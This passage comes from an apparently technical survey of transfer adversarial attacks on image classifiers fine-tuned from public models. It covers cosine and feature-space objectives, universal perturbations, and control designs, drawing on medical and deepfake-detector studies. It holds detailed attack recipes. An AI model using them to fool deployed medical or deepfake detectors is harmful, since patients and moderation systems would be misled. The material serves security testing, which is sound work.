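| Clipart | 11% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Product | 40% | 80% | 29% | 19% |
| Real World | 33% | 75% | 20% | 17% |

PGD examples crafted on the true source fooled the target on about twice as many images as FGSM examples did in three of the four tasks. When the examples were crafted on the ResNet-50 instead, PGD did no better than FGSM on any task. FGSM fooled the target on only three more images in Art, but on 84 more in Product.

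The old explanation accounts for this pattern well. Fitting the change closely to the source's parameters weakens the attack when the target has unrelated parameters, but helps when the target started from the same ones. On Product, the measured advantage of having the exact source is 11 percentage points with FGSM and about 61 with PGD. The one-step results of 2020 therefore probably understate how exposed a fine-tuned model is to an attacker who has its source. A tester should run both attacks, because FGSM can still be the stronger one when the source is only a guess.

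### Larger images and more training data

The digit experiments don't show whether inheritance matters for larger images and training sets. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) independently checked the effect of common initialisation. They trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in 512 by 512 pixel photographs, chest conditions in 256 by 256 pixel X-rays, and cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue. The training sets were far larger than those for the digit targets, with about 39,000 to 147,000 images for training and validation.

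The study used four models of each of two architectures, all trained on the same medical images. Two started from ImageNet weights and two from random weights, so a target could be attacked from a source with the same kind of starting weights or the other kind. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on the −1 to 1 pixel scale, less than a sixth of the 0.125 used in the digit experiment.

The outcome measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair wrongly has an AUC of 0. The figures below are averages over FGSM, PGD and the two architectures, with the source and target always sharing an architecture.

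| Target's start | Source's start | Eyes | Chests | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

In the eye experiments, attacks crafted on a randomly initialized source only slightly reduced the accuracy of the target pretrained on ImageNet, so the target was not simply fragile. Attacks crafted on a source also pretrained on ImageNet completely reversed the target's ranking of healthy and diseased eyes. All the models had trained on the same eye photographs, so a difference in medical training data cannot explain this.

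In the tissue task, by contrast, attacks between two randomly initialised models did more damage than attacks between two ImageNet-pretrained models. Bortsova and colleagues note that ImageNet weights improved ordinary accuracy most on eye images, slightly on chest images and not at all on tissue. The increase in vulnerability to transferred attacks from pretraining followed the same order. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar link when they compared USPS and SVHN as sources for MNIST.

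The amount of target data mattered too. In a second experiment, Bortsova and colleagues trained the targets on a tenth of the data (about 3,900 images for the eye task) and the sources on a larger, separate set of images. The attacks hardly affected the randomly initialised targets. The targets pretrained on ImageNet now did worse under attack than the randomly initialised ones on all three tasks, including tissue.

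That resembles the USPS result, where the independent target was trained on only 74 images and stayed above 80%. A model trained from scratch on very little data may look safe partly because it has learned little of what the source learned. The gap measured with 74 labels may therefore not hold with thousands.

To check whether any change of the same size would do as much harm, Bortsova and colleagues also shuffled each adversarial perturbation randomly across the image, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled versions lowered the AUC of the randomly initialised models by at most 0.01, but at ε = 0.06, shuffled FGSM noise cut the eye model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.73.

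Zhang and colleagues report no such control for the digits, although their largest budget was about twice as big again. Their independent target partly makes up for the missing control, since it withstood perturbations of the same size from the same source. Applying a shuffled perturbation to the fine-tuned target would be a more direct check and would take almost no compute.

Mamede and colleagues used stronger attacks on their deepfake detectors. All the detectors choose between "real" and "manipulated", so an attacker can use any of them as the source without translating labels. Each detector calls an image manipulated when its estimated probability p passes a threshold τ. The attacks therefore aim to lower the source's margin over that threshold:

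m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

One of their two attacks, CW-EOT, looks for a change δ within the budget that works on slightly altered copies of the image as well:

minimise the average over T of max(m(T(x + δ)) + 1, 0)

Here T applies a small random rotation, shift and rescaling, and adds some noise. The attack takes 100 steps, each averaged over ten copies of the input transformed this way. The added 1 makes the attack continue after the source's prediction first changes. With a threshold of 0.5, a copy stops contributing to the update only when the source's estimate for it falls below about 0.27.

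The other attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard suite that runs several attacks in turn. Both attacks fooled their own source on more than 99% of images on average, so success on the source barely distinguished them. On other detectors, CW-EOT's average success rate was 12.31 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. With the detectors' architectures and fine-tuning data held fixed, the advantage of shared pre-training was 21.25 points under CW-EOT and 9.39 points under AutoAttack.

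## Crafting test inputs when the labels differ or are unknown

Most public models have no output for the target's labels, so the attacker cannot use these models to compute the loss on the correct label. A self-supervised encoder learned from unlabelled images, so it has no classes at all and returns only features.

Guide images and soft labels can be used when the target's labels differ from the source's or are unknown, but both require images from the target's classes. A feature-space attack requires only the public encoder g. If the target's encoder still resembles g, the target's head will probably misclassify an input that badly distorts g's features, whatever labels that head uses.

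### The cosine objective

The simplest attack of this kind turns the features of the altered image x′ as far as possible from those of the original x:

maximise 1 − cos(g(x′), g(x)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula uses no labels. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* applies this basic kind of attack to its 352 fine-tuned models.

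Suppose an encoder produces only two features and gives (3, 4) for the original image. The table compares some possible results of an attack.

| Features of x′ | Cosine with (3, 4) | Objective | Distance from (3, 4) | Chance of a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 9% |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 1 | 7.1 | 50% |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 2 | 10 | 100% |

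The last column assumes a target with two classes, whose head separates them with a straight boundary through the origin, pointing in a random direction. The chance that this boundary falls between two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180°. Moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would change the prediction of a head that compares the two features, but not of one that adds them. Since the attacker doesn't know the head, a wider angle is more likely to work. Real heads are not random and their boundaries needn't pass through the origin, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

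The second row shows a limitation of the cosine. Doubling both features moves the vector far but does not change its direction, so it does not help the attack.

PGD can maximise this objective like any other loss, but it cannot start from the original image, because the cosine there is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore starts from a random point inside the budget. If the features at that point are (4, 3), the gradient of the objective is about (0.034, −0.045), so raising the first feature and lowering the second would widen the angle. The attacker backpropagates this gradient through the encoder to the pixels and takes an ordinary PGD step.

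### Attacks on one image at a time

*Headless Horseman* (2020) first tests how much an attacker loses by ignoring the source's head. The test used networks trained on CIFAR10 from different random starts, so source and target had the same labels but no weights in common. For each class k, the attacker averages the features of its images to get a centroid μ_k, then treats the distances ‖g(x′) − μ_k‖ as if they were class scores. Minimising the usual loss for the correct class then pushes the features away from the correct centroid and towards the others. (The printed formula has the attacker maximise this loss, but the accompanying explanation only works with minimising.)

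Between two ResNet18 networks at ε = 8/255, this attack cut the target's accuracy to 10.57%, and ordinary PGD with the source's head cut it to 11.01%. At 4/255, PGD was slightly better, cutting accuracy to 35.24%, compared with 37.64% for this attack. The source's features alone were therefore about as useful as its full classifier. Computing the centroids still requires labelled images from the target's task.

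The paper's second attack, called "label-blind", doesn't need the target's labels. The attacker runs the image through a public ImageNet classifier, picks one of the classes it rates as likely, and uses PGD to push the image towards that class. For a picture of a horse, the classifier might rank a breed of horse first and "ox" second, and the attacker would push towards "ox". The target may have no class for oxen, but this doesn't matter because the ImageNet label only gives the attack a direction in feature space. Aiming for likely classes worked better than aiming for unlikely ones.

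The target in this test was a frozen ImageNet encoder with a new last layer for CIFAR10. It misclassified 22.10% of the ordinary test images and 66.19% after an 80-step attack at 8/255. Random noise of the same magnitude raised the error to 44.38%, so about half the increase could be due to a general sensitivity to noise. The encoder is described as both ResNet50 and ResNet18, so it is also unclear how well the source and target matched.

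Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, developed the cosine objective into a much stronger attack on vision transformers. Each layer of a vision transformer returns a set of feature vectors called tokens, for example 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. An attacker could join them into one vector of 151,296 numbers and compute a single cosine, but Zheng and colleagues argue that cosines between such long vectors tend towards the same value. They compute one cosine per token and average them:

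L_k(x, x′) = (1/|T|)·Σ cos(g_k(x)_t, g_k(x′)_t), summed over the tokens t in T

Here g_k is the output of layer k, and the attack minimises L_k. Averaging also prevents long token vectors from masking changes in short ones. Suppose the attack leaves a token vector of length 10 unchanged and reverses one of length 1. The cosine of the joined vectors is 0.98, close to the value of 1 for no change, while the average of the two cosines is 0. In practice, the averaged version was only slightly better than the plain cosine, and not in every case.

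A tester who reimplements the attack should subtract the gradient at each step. The published update rule adds it, which would bring the features back towards the original.

The choice of layer mattered more. Zheng and colleagues attacked public models with three kinds of pre-training and measured how far the cosine fell at each layer. The weakest layers were 1 to 3 in a model pre-trained with MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and 7 to 9 in a model pre-trained with DINO, another self-supervised method. In a model pre-trained with AugReg, which uses labelled images, they were the last two, 11 and 12.

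The attack therefore searches for weak layers. It first takes three steps against layer 1 and stops if the average cosine similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it starts again and spends 20 steps jointly attacking all layers from a third of the way up to the top. It then picks the four layers with the lowest cosine similarities and attacks only those for 20 steps from a fresh random start.

An attacker who cannot query the target can also use the final cosine to compare several versions of an input on the source and send only the one with the lowest value. On CIFAR10 models, a lower cosine on the source went with more errors on the target, whichever layer the attack used.

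Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on ten datasets, including cars, pets, aircraft, textures and house numbers, with a budget of 10/255. The average success rate was 93.11% when the owner had retrained every layer, and just over 95% with LoRA and with AdaptFormer, which also adds small trainable parts.

These rates count every wrong answer on the test set, including those the target gives without an attack. Before the attack, the fully retrained models already misclassified about 14% of the images on average, and the MAE-based aircraft model misclassified 52%. The attack is still very strong after accounting for these errors, since it cut average accuracy from about 86% to 7%. It was much less effective against the DINO-based house-number model, which misclassified only 37.09% of the attacked images.

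A model that gave the same answer to every image in a dataset with ten equally common classes would get about 90% of them wrong. The MAE-based CIFAR10 model's error rate reached 89.92% under attack, so its answers had become no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the settings of every attack they compared and reported the best results, which an attacker without access to the target could not do reliably.

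### One perturbation for every image

An attacker who can't see the image beforehand needs a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a pattern that shifts each pixel by at most ten intensity levels and changed the label that VGG-F, an ImageNet classifier, gave to 93.7% of images. The method goes through a set of images and adjusts the pattern until each one crosses a label boundary. It therefore needs a source model with labels, and it uses that model's boundaries rather than the target's.

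Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the boundaries with a goal for the encoder's lowest layer:

maximise the average over x of ‖g₁(x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The pattern δ makes the first layer's features as large as possible on ImageNet images, so that they drown out the useful ones. In the two-feature example, going from (3, 4) to (6, 8) raises the squared length from 25 to 100, so this objective rewards a change that doesn't affect the cosine. Ban and Dong chose the first layer because they found that the lower layers' parameters change least during fine-tuning. In their strongest version, the attacker also optimises the pattern on images of pure noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that it depends less on what ImageNet images look like.

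The patterns were tested on ten classification tasks and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or almost 13 of 255 intensity steps. The table shows the average share of test images that the fine-tuned models misclassified.

| Source | Pattern from the first layer | Pattern from label boundaries | Every pixel brightened by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, SimCLRv2 | 72.20% | 43.86% | 12.97% |
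| ResNet50, SimCLRv2 | 77.80% | 55.16% | 13.76% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 95.30% | 55.16% | 12.52% |

SimCLRv2 is another self-supervised method. Ban and Dong added a classification head to each encoder to compute the boundary-based patterns. The last column shows that the errors require a particular pattern, not just a change of that size, although uniform brightening is a milder test than random noise.

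An attack's success on the source model was a poor predictor of its success on the fine-tuned models. On ImageNet itself, the boundary-based pattern for ResNet101 caused errors on 88.14% of images, and the basic version of Ban and Dong's attack on only 37.44%. On the fine-tuned models, the boundary-based pattern's error rate was about 44%, while Ban and Dong's attack reached about 67%.

Ban and Dong explain the reversal by how closely the gradients from different images align. For ResNet101, the average cosine between two gradients was 0.61 for their attack and 0.002 for the boundary-based one. If the gradients align across ImageNet images, a pattern built from them may well work on images from a new task. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another boundary-based attack, which used momentum, had the lowest alignment of the eight attacks they compared and still had the second-highest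 success rate on the fine-tuned models.

The averages again cover very different results. With the ResNet101 source, the best pattern caused errors on 94.99% of pet photographs but only 11.40% of house numbers. Ban and Dong ran each experiment once, saved each pattern at four points during the optimisation, and reported the best of the four. An attacker with no access to the target would have to guess which one to use.

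Further fine-tuning made one target more vulnerable to perturbed images. After five passes through the STL10 training data, it correctly classified 95.38% of ordinary images and 55.02% of perturbed ones. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on ordinary images but fallen to 28.96% on perturbed ones.

Ban and Dong's attacker has the source's training images. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, removed that assumption. Their attack, AdvEncoder, uses whatever images the attacker has to hand. It trains a generator that turns one fixed block of noise into one pattern, and its loss has three parts:

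L = L_adv + 5·L_hfc + L_q

Minimising L_adv makes the features of each altered image less similar to those of its original than to those of other images. L_hfc rewards changes in fine texture, and L_q keeps the pattern small. Zhou and colleagues added L_hfc because an image's features can move far without leaving the region for its class. They reasoned that networks rely heavily on texture, so changing it is more likely to push the features out of that region.

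Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet18 encoders from 14 pre-training methods on four tasks. At ε = 10/255, the average success rate was about 79% for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10 and 74% for those pre-trained on ImageNet. In another version, the attacker pastes a visible patch over 3% of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. The patch usually did better, with averages between 78% and 95% depending on the encoder, but it can change the pixels it covers by any amount. In defining the success rate, they don't specify whether it includes images the target already got wrong.

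In a comparison on six ImageNet encoders, where the attacker used CIFAR10 images and the target's task was STL10, AdvEncoder averaged 56% and the best version of Ban and Dong's attack averaged 42%. The older attack was at a disadvantage because it normally uses ImageNet, but the result suggests that AdvEncoder is the better choice for an attacker who lacks the pre-training data. Most of these results provide little evidence about heavily retrained models, because Zhou and colleagues retrained the whole encoder for only one of the 14 methods. They report that the attack still worked well in that case.

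### Natural images against medical classifiers

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested whether a hospital can stop outsiders from crafting an attack by keeping its scans private. They computed universal perturbations from 100,000 everyday photographs and added them to medical images. The target classifiers, for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, were all fine-tuned from ImageNet models.

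Minagi and colleagues computed the perturbations on the fine-tuned medical models, with full access to their weights, and took only the images from elsewhere, so this was not a transferred attack in the sense of the other experiments. The results show that keeping the data secret gives little protection once an attacker has the weights. They do not show that an attacker could succeed with the public ImageNet model alone.

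The perturbation budget was 4% of the size of an average image for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. Against the Inception V3 design, the perturbations changed the model's answer for about 80% of skin images, 50% of X-rays and 40% to 60% of retinal scans. The X-ray model labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs "pneumonia", so the attack learned to push images towards "normal". This explains the 50% rate, because half of the test X-rays were already normal and the push did not change their label.

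Targeted perturbations mostly worked too. One made the Inception V3 model label 97.1% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 14.5% under random noise. The same attack on a VGG16 model reached only 10.5%, about the same as noise.

To see whether pre-training was responsible, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception V3 models from random weights and attacked them with twice the budget. Perturbations made from ImageNet pictures changed the predictions for 50.0% of skin images and 22.2% of X-rays, well below the rates for the fine-tuned models. But they changed the classification of 75.3% of retinal scans, about the same as perturbations made from real retinal scans (74.5%). Random noise changed less than 10% of predictions on every task. ImageNet pre-training therefore seems to make everyday photographs more useful to an attacker on some tasks, but some models are vulnerable without it.

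### Choosing the wrong label without knowing the labels

Pushing features away from the original can cause an error but can't determine which error. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, from 2026, gives the attacker some control through a "threat image" x_t, whose label the target should wrongly give to everything else. The attacker trains a generator G to minimise

2·‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂, where x′ = x + G(x)

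The first term pulls the features towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small. The threat image serves the same purpose as Wang and colleagues' guide image, but their attack solves a new optimisation problem for every input. Here the attacker trains the generator once and can then use it to produce a perturbation for any new image in a single pass.

The attack is independent of the task, but its perturbations are not universal, because G produces a different one for each image. A single pattern can push many images away from their starting points, but it has much more trouble moving them all to the same point. When one experiment replaced G with a single fixed pattern, the share of images that received the threat image's label fell from over 99.9% on each of three datasets to averages of 35%, 76% and 9%.

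The main tests used ten small, frozen self-supervised encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. Average success varied with the images used to train the attacker's generator and those the target classified, from 60.83% for a generator trained on CIFAR10 and a target that classified animal photographs to 100% when both used CIFAR10. After the owner retrained the encoder on STL10, success averaged between 84.26% and 100% for six encoders. The paper attributes the high success to how little the encoder's weights had changed, so heavier retraining could give a different result.

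The cosine was a risky choice for this aim. In a comparison of six encoders on CIFAR10, the attack with Euclidean distance succeeded on at least 99.98% of images for every encoder. With the cosine, it succeeded on 100% for three encoders, 11% for one and 0% for two. Features that point in the same direction as the threat image's may still have a very different length, and the head can then give another label. On STL10, however, the cosine did better for one encoder, reaching 100% compared with 73% for Euclidean distance, so both are worth trying.

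These success rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks, because the paper mentions a budget ε without giving its value. When the attacker trained the generator against one encoder and used it on others pre-trained by different methods, the target gave the chosen label for 73% of images on average, with individual pairs ranging from under 4% to almost 100%. Much of the attack's success may therefore come from patterns that many encoders recognise, rather than from weaknesses particular to the source.

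### Per-image or universal

Zheng and colleagues tested their own attack and Ban and Dong's universal attack on the same vision transformers, both at 10/255. The table shows average error rates over the ten datasets after full fine-tuning. The error rates without an attack are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Source's pre-training | No attack | Universal perturbation | Per-image attack |
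|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 18% | 95% | 95% |
| DINO | 12% | 23% | 88% |
| AugReg | 13% | 34% | 96% |

The per-image attack made the DINO models wrong on nearly nine in ten images, but a tester who tried only the universal perturbation would have judged them fairly safe. On the MAE models, the two attacks were about equally effective.

Part of the difference comes from which layers the attacks use. Ban and Dong's pattern disrupts the first layer, where MAE models are weakest, while DINO and AugReg models are weakest further up. NRDM, an older per-image attack that Zheng and colleagues fixed at layer 8, caused errors on 71% of images for the MAE models, compared with 95% for the universal pattern. An attack tailored to each image can therefore do worse than a universal one if it uses the wrong layer. The fixed-pattern experiment in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* isolates the advantage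 of per-image perturbations better because it kept the objective the same, but it covers only targeted attacks.

The two kinds of attack also suit different attackers. A per-image attack requires the finished image and time to alter it, for example before uploading a photograph to a moderation system or an identity check. Zheng and colleagues' method takes up to 43 gradient steps per image. A universal perturbation can take tens of thousands of steps to prepare, but the attacker then only has to add it to each image. It is the right test when the attacker can't see the images in advance, as when malicious software alters a live camera feed, or when the attacker wants one pattern that works against many customers of the same public model. A printed patch in front of a camera would need a separate test, since the attackers in these experiments altered the image files directly.

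If the attacker can prepare each image, a tester should run both per-image and universal attacks and report the higher rate. Trying shallow, middle and deep layers makes sense for the per-image attack, because the weakest layer depends on how the source was trained. Universal perturbations that still work after fine-tuning are also evidence about which features the target inherited.

The scores from before 2025 are mainly useful for comparing attacks. They come from encoders that were small even then, so current models need to be tested separately. Those tests should include a control with random noise of the same size as the perturbation, because such noise accounted for about half of the extra errors in *Headless Horseman*. Zheng and colleagues' main comparison lacks this control, and neither they nor Ban and Dong tested their perturbations on a model for the same task that was not derived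 from the source.

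## Choosing source-target pairs and independent controls

Suppose adversarial examples crafted on a public source model fool a classifier fine-tuned from it 60% of the time. The classifier may have inherited the source's weaknesses, or it may be so fragile that examples from any similar model would fool it as often. A tester can check by trying the same examples on an independent control, a model trained for the same task without the source's weights. If they fool the control 55% of the time, the classifier's origin hardly matters, but a rate of 10% means it matters a great deal, provided the two models are alike in everything else that affects transfer.

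### What the control must share

Training data can affect transfer as much as inheritance does. Bortsova and colleagues tested attacks between medical models of the same architecture, all trained from random initialisation. The attack cut the target's AUC from 0.87 to 0.41 when source and target had trained on the same tissue images, but only to 0.67 when the source had trained on an equally large, separate set from the same collection. If the source shares training images with the fine-tuned model but not with the control, a tester could easily mistake the effect of the shared data for an effect of inheritance.

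Class balance in the data also affects transfer. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) trained 72 image classifiers on three two-class tasks, such as telling men from women. When the classes were split 20/80, attacks from any source could easily make images from the rarer class pass as the more common one, but the reverse was very hard.

Architecture had an even larger effect than data in the tissue experiment. With the same training images but a different architecture, the attack cut the AUC only to 0.71.

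Accuracy on unattacked inputs is harder to match, because a model trained from scratch on little data often performs poorly. In Bortsova and colleagues' test with small training sets, attacks from a source with the target's architecture and type of initialisation cut the AUC of the pre-trained eye models from 0.88 to 0.13, but that of the randomly initialised models only from 0.61 to 0.60. The randomly initialised models ranked patients little better than chance before the attack, so they had little performance to lose.

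A tester cannot simply correct for a difference in accuracy, because lower accuracy doesn't always make a model look safer. Alecci and colleagues compared tasks and found that attacks transferred poorly between models that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, but well between the less accurate models that distinguished men from women. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four commercial image-recognition services and found that their ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by resistance to transferred attacks.

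The training method should match as well, especially if the owner used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer much better between two adversarially trained classifiers than between other pairs, even when their architectures differ. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that adversarially trained sources produce examples that transfer better. If only the fine-tuned model and its source had adversarial training, higher transfer caused by their shared method could be mistaken for an effect of inheritance.

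The length of the source model's training can also affect transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that a source that stopped training early can produce more successful attacks on the target than one with the target's architecture and training procedure. A tester who compares two sources should therefore train them to a similar stage.

### What the control must not inherit

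A control can inherit weaknesses without receiving any weights. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, wanted to detect stolen copies of a model. They trained some networks from scratch on the labels that the original model gave to CIFAR-10 images, and others on the true labels. They then crafted examples to fool the first group but not the second, and scored them by

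conferrability = S·(1 − R)

Here S is the share of copies that give the original's wrong label, and R is the share of independent models that do. At the smallest of seven perturbation budgets, S averaged 85% and R 42%, for a score of 0.49. None of the models had inherited weights, so the copies' higher rate must have come from learning the original's labels. A control should therefore never be trained on the source's outputs.

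Lukas and colleagues designed their examples to separate copies from independent models, so ordinary attacks will usually show a smaller gap. Examples from an older fingerprinting method, IPGuard, succeeded on 17.61% of copies and 16.29% of independent models. A larger budget can also shrink the gap. At the largest budget, 15 times the smallest, S rose to 98% and R to 75%, which reduced the gap from 43 points to 23. If the budget is so large that almost any model fails, a control provides little information.

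The best control for a fine-tuned model is usually a second model with the same architecture, pre-trained on the same data from a different random initialization and fine-tuned with the same recipe. It would probably be about as accurate as the real target but share no weights with the source. If pre-training a large model again costs too much, another public model can stand in, as long as it isn't derived from the source.

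With two pre-trained models, A and B, and a target fine-tuned from each, the tester can run all four attacks and calculate

advantage = ½(T_AA + T_BB) − ½(T_AB + T_BA)

where T_AB is the success rate from source A against the target built on B. A target that is easy to fool from anywhere raises one rate in each half of the formula, so its general weakness cancels out. So does the general strength of a source.

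### When averages mislead

Large studies often compare thousands of source-target pairs and average the results by group, which can make a factor appear to affect transfer when it doesn't. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time when source and target share an architecture and 10% when they don't, and pre-training makes no difference. If half of the pairs with the same pre-training share an architecture, but only a tenth of the other pairs do, the average success rates are 20% and 12%, so shared pre-training appears to increase transfer.

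| | Architecture shared | Architecture different | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pre-training | 30% (half the pairs) | 10% (half the pairs) | 20% |
| Different pre-training | 30% (a tenth of the pairs) | 10% (nine-tenths of the pairs) | 12% |

Within each architecture column, the groups with and without shared pre-training do not differ, although the overall average is 8 percentage points higher for the group with shared pre-training. A matched comparison subtracts one group from the other within each column, then averages the differences.

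Matching models on a property works only if that property varies separately from the others in the experiment. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks worked much better when source and target shared an architecture, and barely worked when they didn't. But they made all 72 models by fine-tuning AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG11, so two models with the same architecture had probably also started from the same public weights. Shared initialisation may therefore explain part of their result.

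In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied a simplified version of the same scheme to detectors of manipulated faces. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker and defender shared a dataset, a model architecture, both or neither. This sorting shows how attacks perform under realistic mismatches, but two models in the same category can differ in other ways, including their pre-training.

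### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate these properties. They trained one detector for every combination of

- six backbones, half of them convolutional networks (EfficientNet-B4, ResNet34 and Xception) and half transformers (Swin-T, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16);
- two kinds of pre-training: ImageNet classification and face recognition;
- five sets of deepfakes: face swaps, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, and all four together.

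That makes 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs, since each detector can be the source for attacks on the other 59. For every detector, the team altered the same 2,000 fake images once with AutoAttack and once with CW-EOT, which averages over slightly transformed copies.

Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of shared pre-training by holding everything else about a source-target pair fixed. For example, the source might be an Xception trained on face swaps and the target a Swin-T trained on edited faces. Each can start from either of two kinds of pre-training, which gives four pairs. They took the average success rate of the two pairs with matching pre-training and subtracted the average for the two mismatched pairs, then averaged the differences over 870 such comparisons.

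This is the four-way comparison of models A and B on a large scale, and it has the same benefit. Every detector appears in both matched and mismatched pairs, so any general difference in how easy the two groups are to fool largely cancels out. The detectors pre-trained on ImageNet performed considerably better, with an average AUC of 81.7% on a mixed test set, compared with 68.8% for those pre-trained on faces.

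The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared property | Comparisons | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 90 | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pre-training | 870 | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Deepfake training data | 132 | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
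| Architecture family | 100 | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

The "architecture family" comparison covers source-target pairs within and across two families, convolutional networks and transformers, but excludes pairs with the same backbone. The training-data comparison excludes detectors trained on all four kinds of deepfake.

The 3,540 pairs are not independent observations, since each detector takes part in 118 of them. One unusually fragile detector could distort many results, so Mamede and colleagues removed one detector at a time, recalculated each estimate and based the intervals on how much the estimate changed. All eight effects remained significant after a correction for the study's 19 tests. The ranking of the main effects also stayed the same when the team removed a whole backbone or training set.

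How well a source model works seems to depend on the target. Convolutional networks were not reliably better sources for transformers than transformers were for them, and neither kind of pre-training had a clear advantage as a source for the other. Mao and colleagues' results fit this. When they pre-trained their source models on ImageNet, the error rate of the four cloud services fell by 1.8 percentage points on everyday objects. On gender classification, which they could test on only three of the services, it rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points. The attacker couldn't know how the services had trained their own models, so these figures can't be used to judge pairs with matching pre-training.

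The most important factor differed between the attacks. Sharing a backbone helped AutoAttack 8.86 points more than CW-EOT, while sharing pre-training or deepfake data helped CW-EOT more, by 11.86 and 15.84 points respectively. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone respond to tiny changes in similar ways, which AutoAttack exploits. Models trained on the same data may rely on the same visual cues even if their architectures differ, and CW-EOT may be better at disrupting those cues.

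This explanation is plausible, because a perturbation that survives small rotations and shifts is less likely to depend on one network's exact response to each pixel. But they did not measure the models' gradients or features. CW-EOT also keeps optimizing the perturbation after it has fooled the source, so the transformations may not fully explain the difference. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which sources are most dangerous.

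The team trained each of the 60 combinations only once, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary if the same detectors were retrained. Detectors with different pre-training also had different fine-tuning settings and, for most backbones, different input pixel scaling. These differences may explain part of the pre-training effect.

### Shared pre-training without shared weights

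Models with different architectures cannot start from the same weights, so a pair in Mamede and colleagues' study has a common initialisation only if its two models share both pre-training and backbone. Of the 1,740 pairs with the same pre-training, 240 also share a backbone.

The source and target have different backbones in 750 of the 870 comparisons behind the 21.25-point effect, so that figure mostly measures what different networks learn from similar pre-training. Mamede and colleagues interpret it as evidence that fine-tuning does not erase sensitivities inherited from pre-training. The figure supports that claim in a broad sense, but it does not estimate the effect of inherited weights.

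The 22.34-point backbone effect under AutoAttack is confounded in a different way. In 40 of its 90 comparisons, the source and target share both a backbone and pre-training, so they also start from the same weights. In the other 50, they share only the backbone architecture.

The published averages allow a rough comparison between sharing a backbone with and without common weights. AutoAttack succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time between detectors with different pre-training, and one in six of those pairs shared a backbone. Even if all the successes came from that sixth, its average could not exceed about 18%, allowing for rounding, so sharing a backbone added at most about 18 points on average in the 50 comparisons without common weights. The average increase over all 90 comparisons was 22.34 points, so sharing a backbone must have added an average of at least 27 points in the 40 with common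 weights.

A shared backbone thus helped AutoAttack considerably more when the starting weights were also the same. This doesn't prove that the weights are responsible, because the study didn't include a pair of ResNet34s trained on ImageNet from different random starts, which might also resemble each other closely.

A similar check is possible with the medical models of Bortsova and colleagues, who repeated their attacks across two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The table gives the AUC of the targets pre-trained on ImageNet. A lower AUC means a more successful attack.

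| Task | No attack | Same architecture, random source | Same architecture, ImageNet source | Different architecture, random source | Different architecture, ImageNet source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Chests | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Tissue | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

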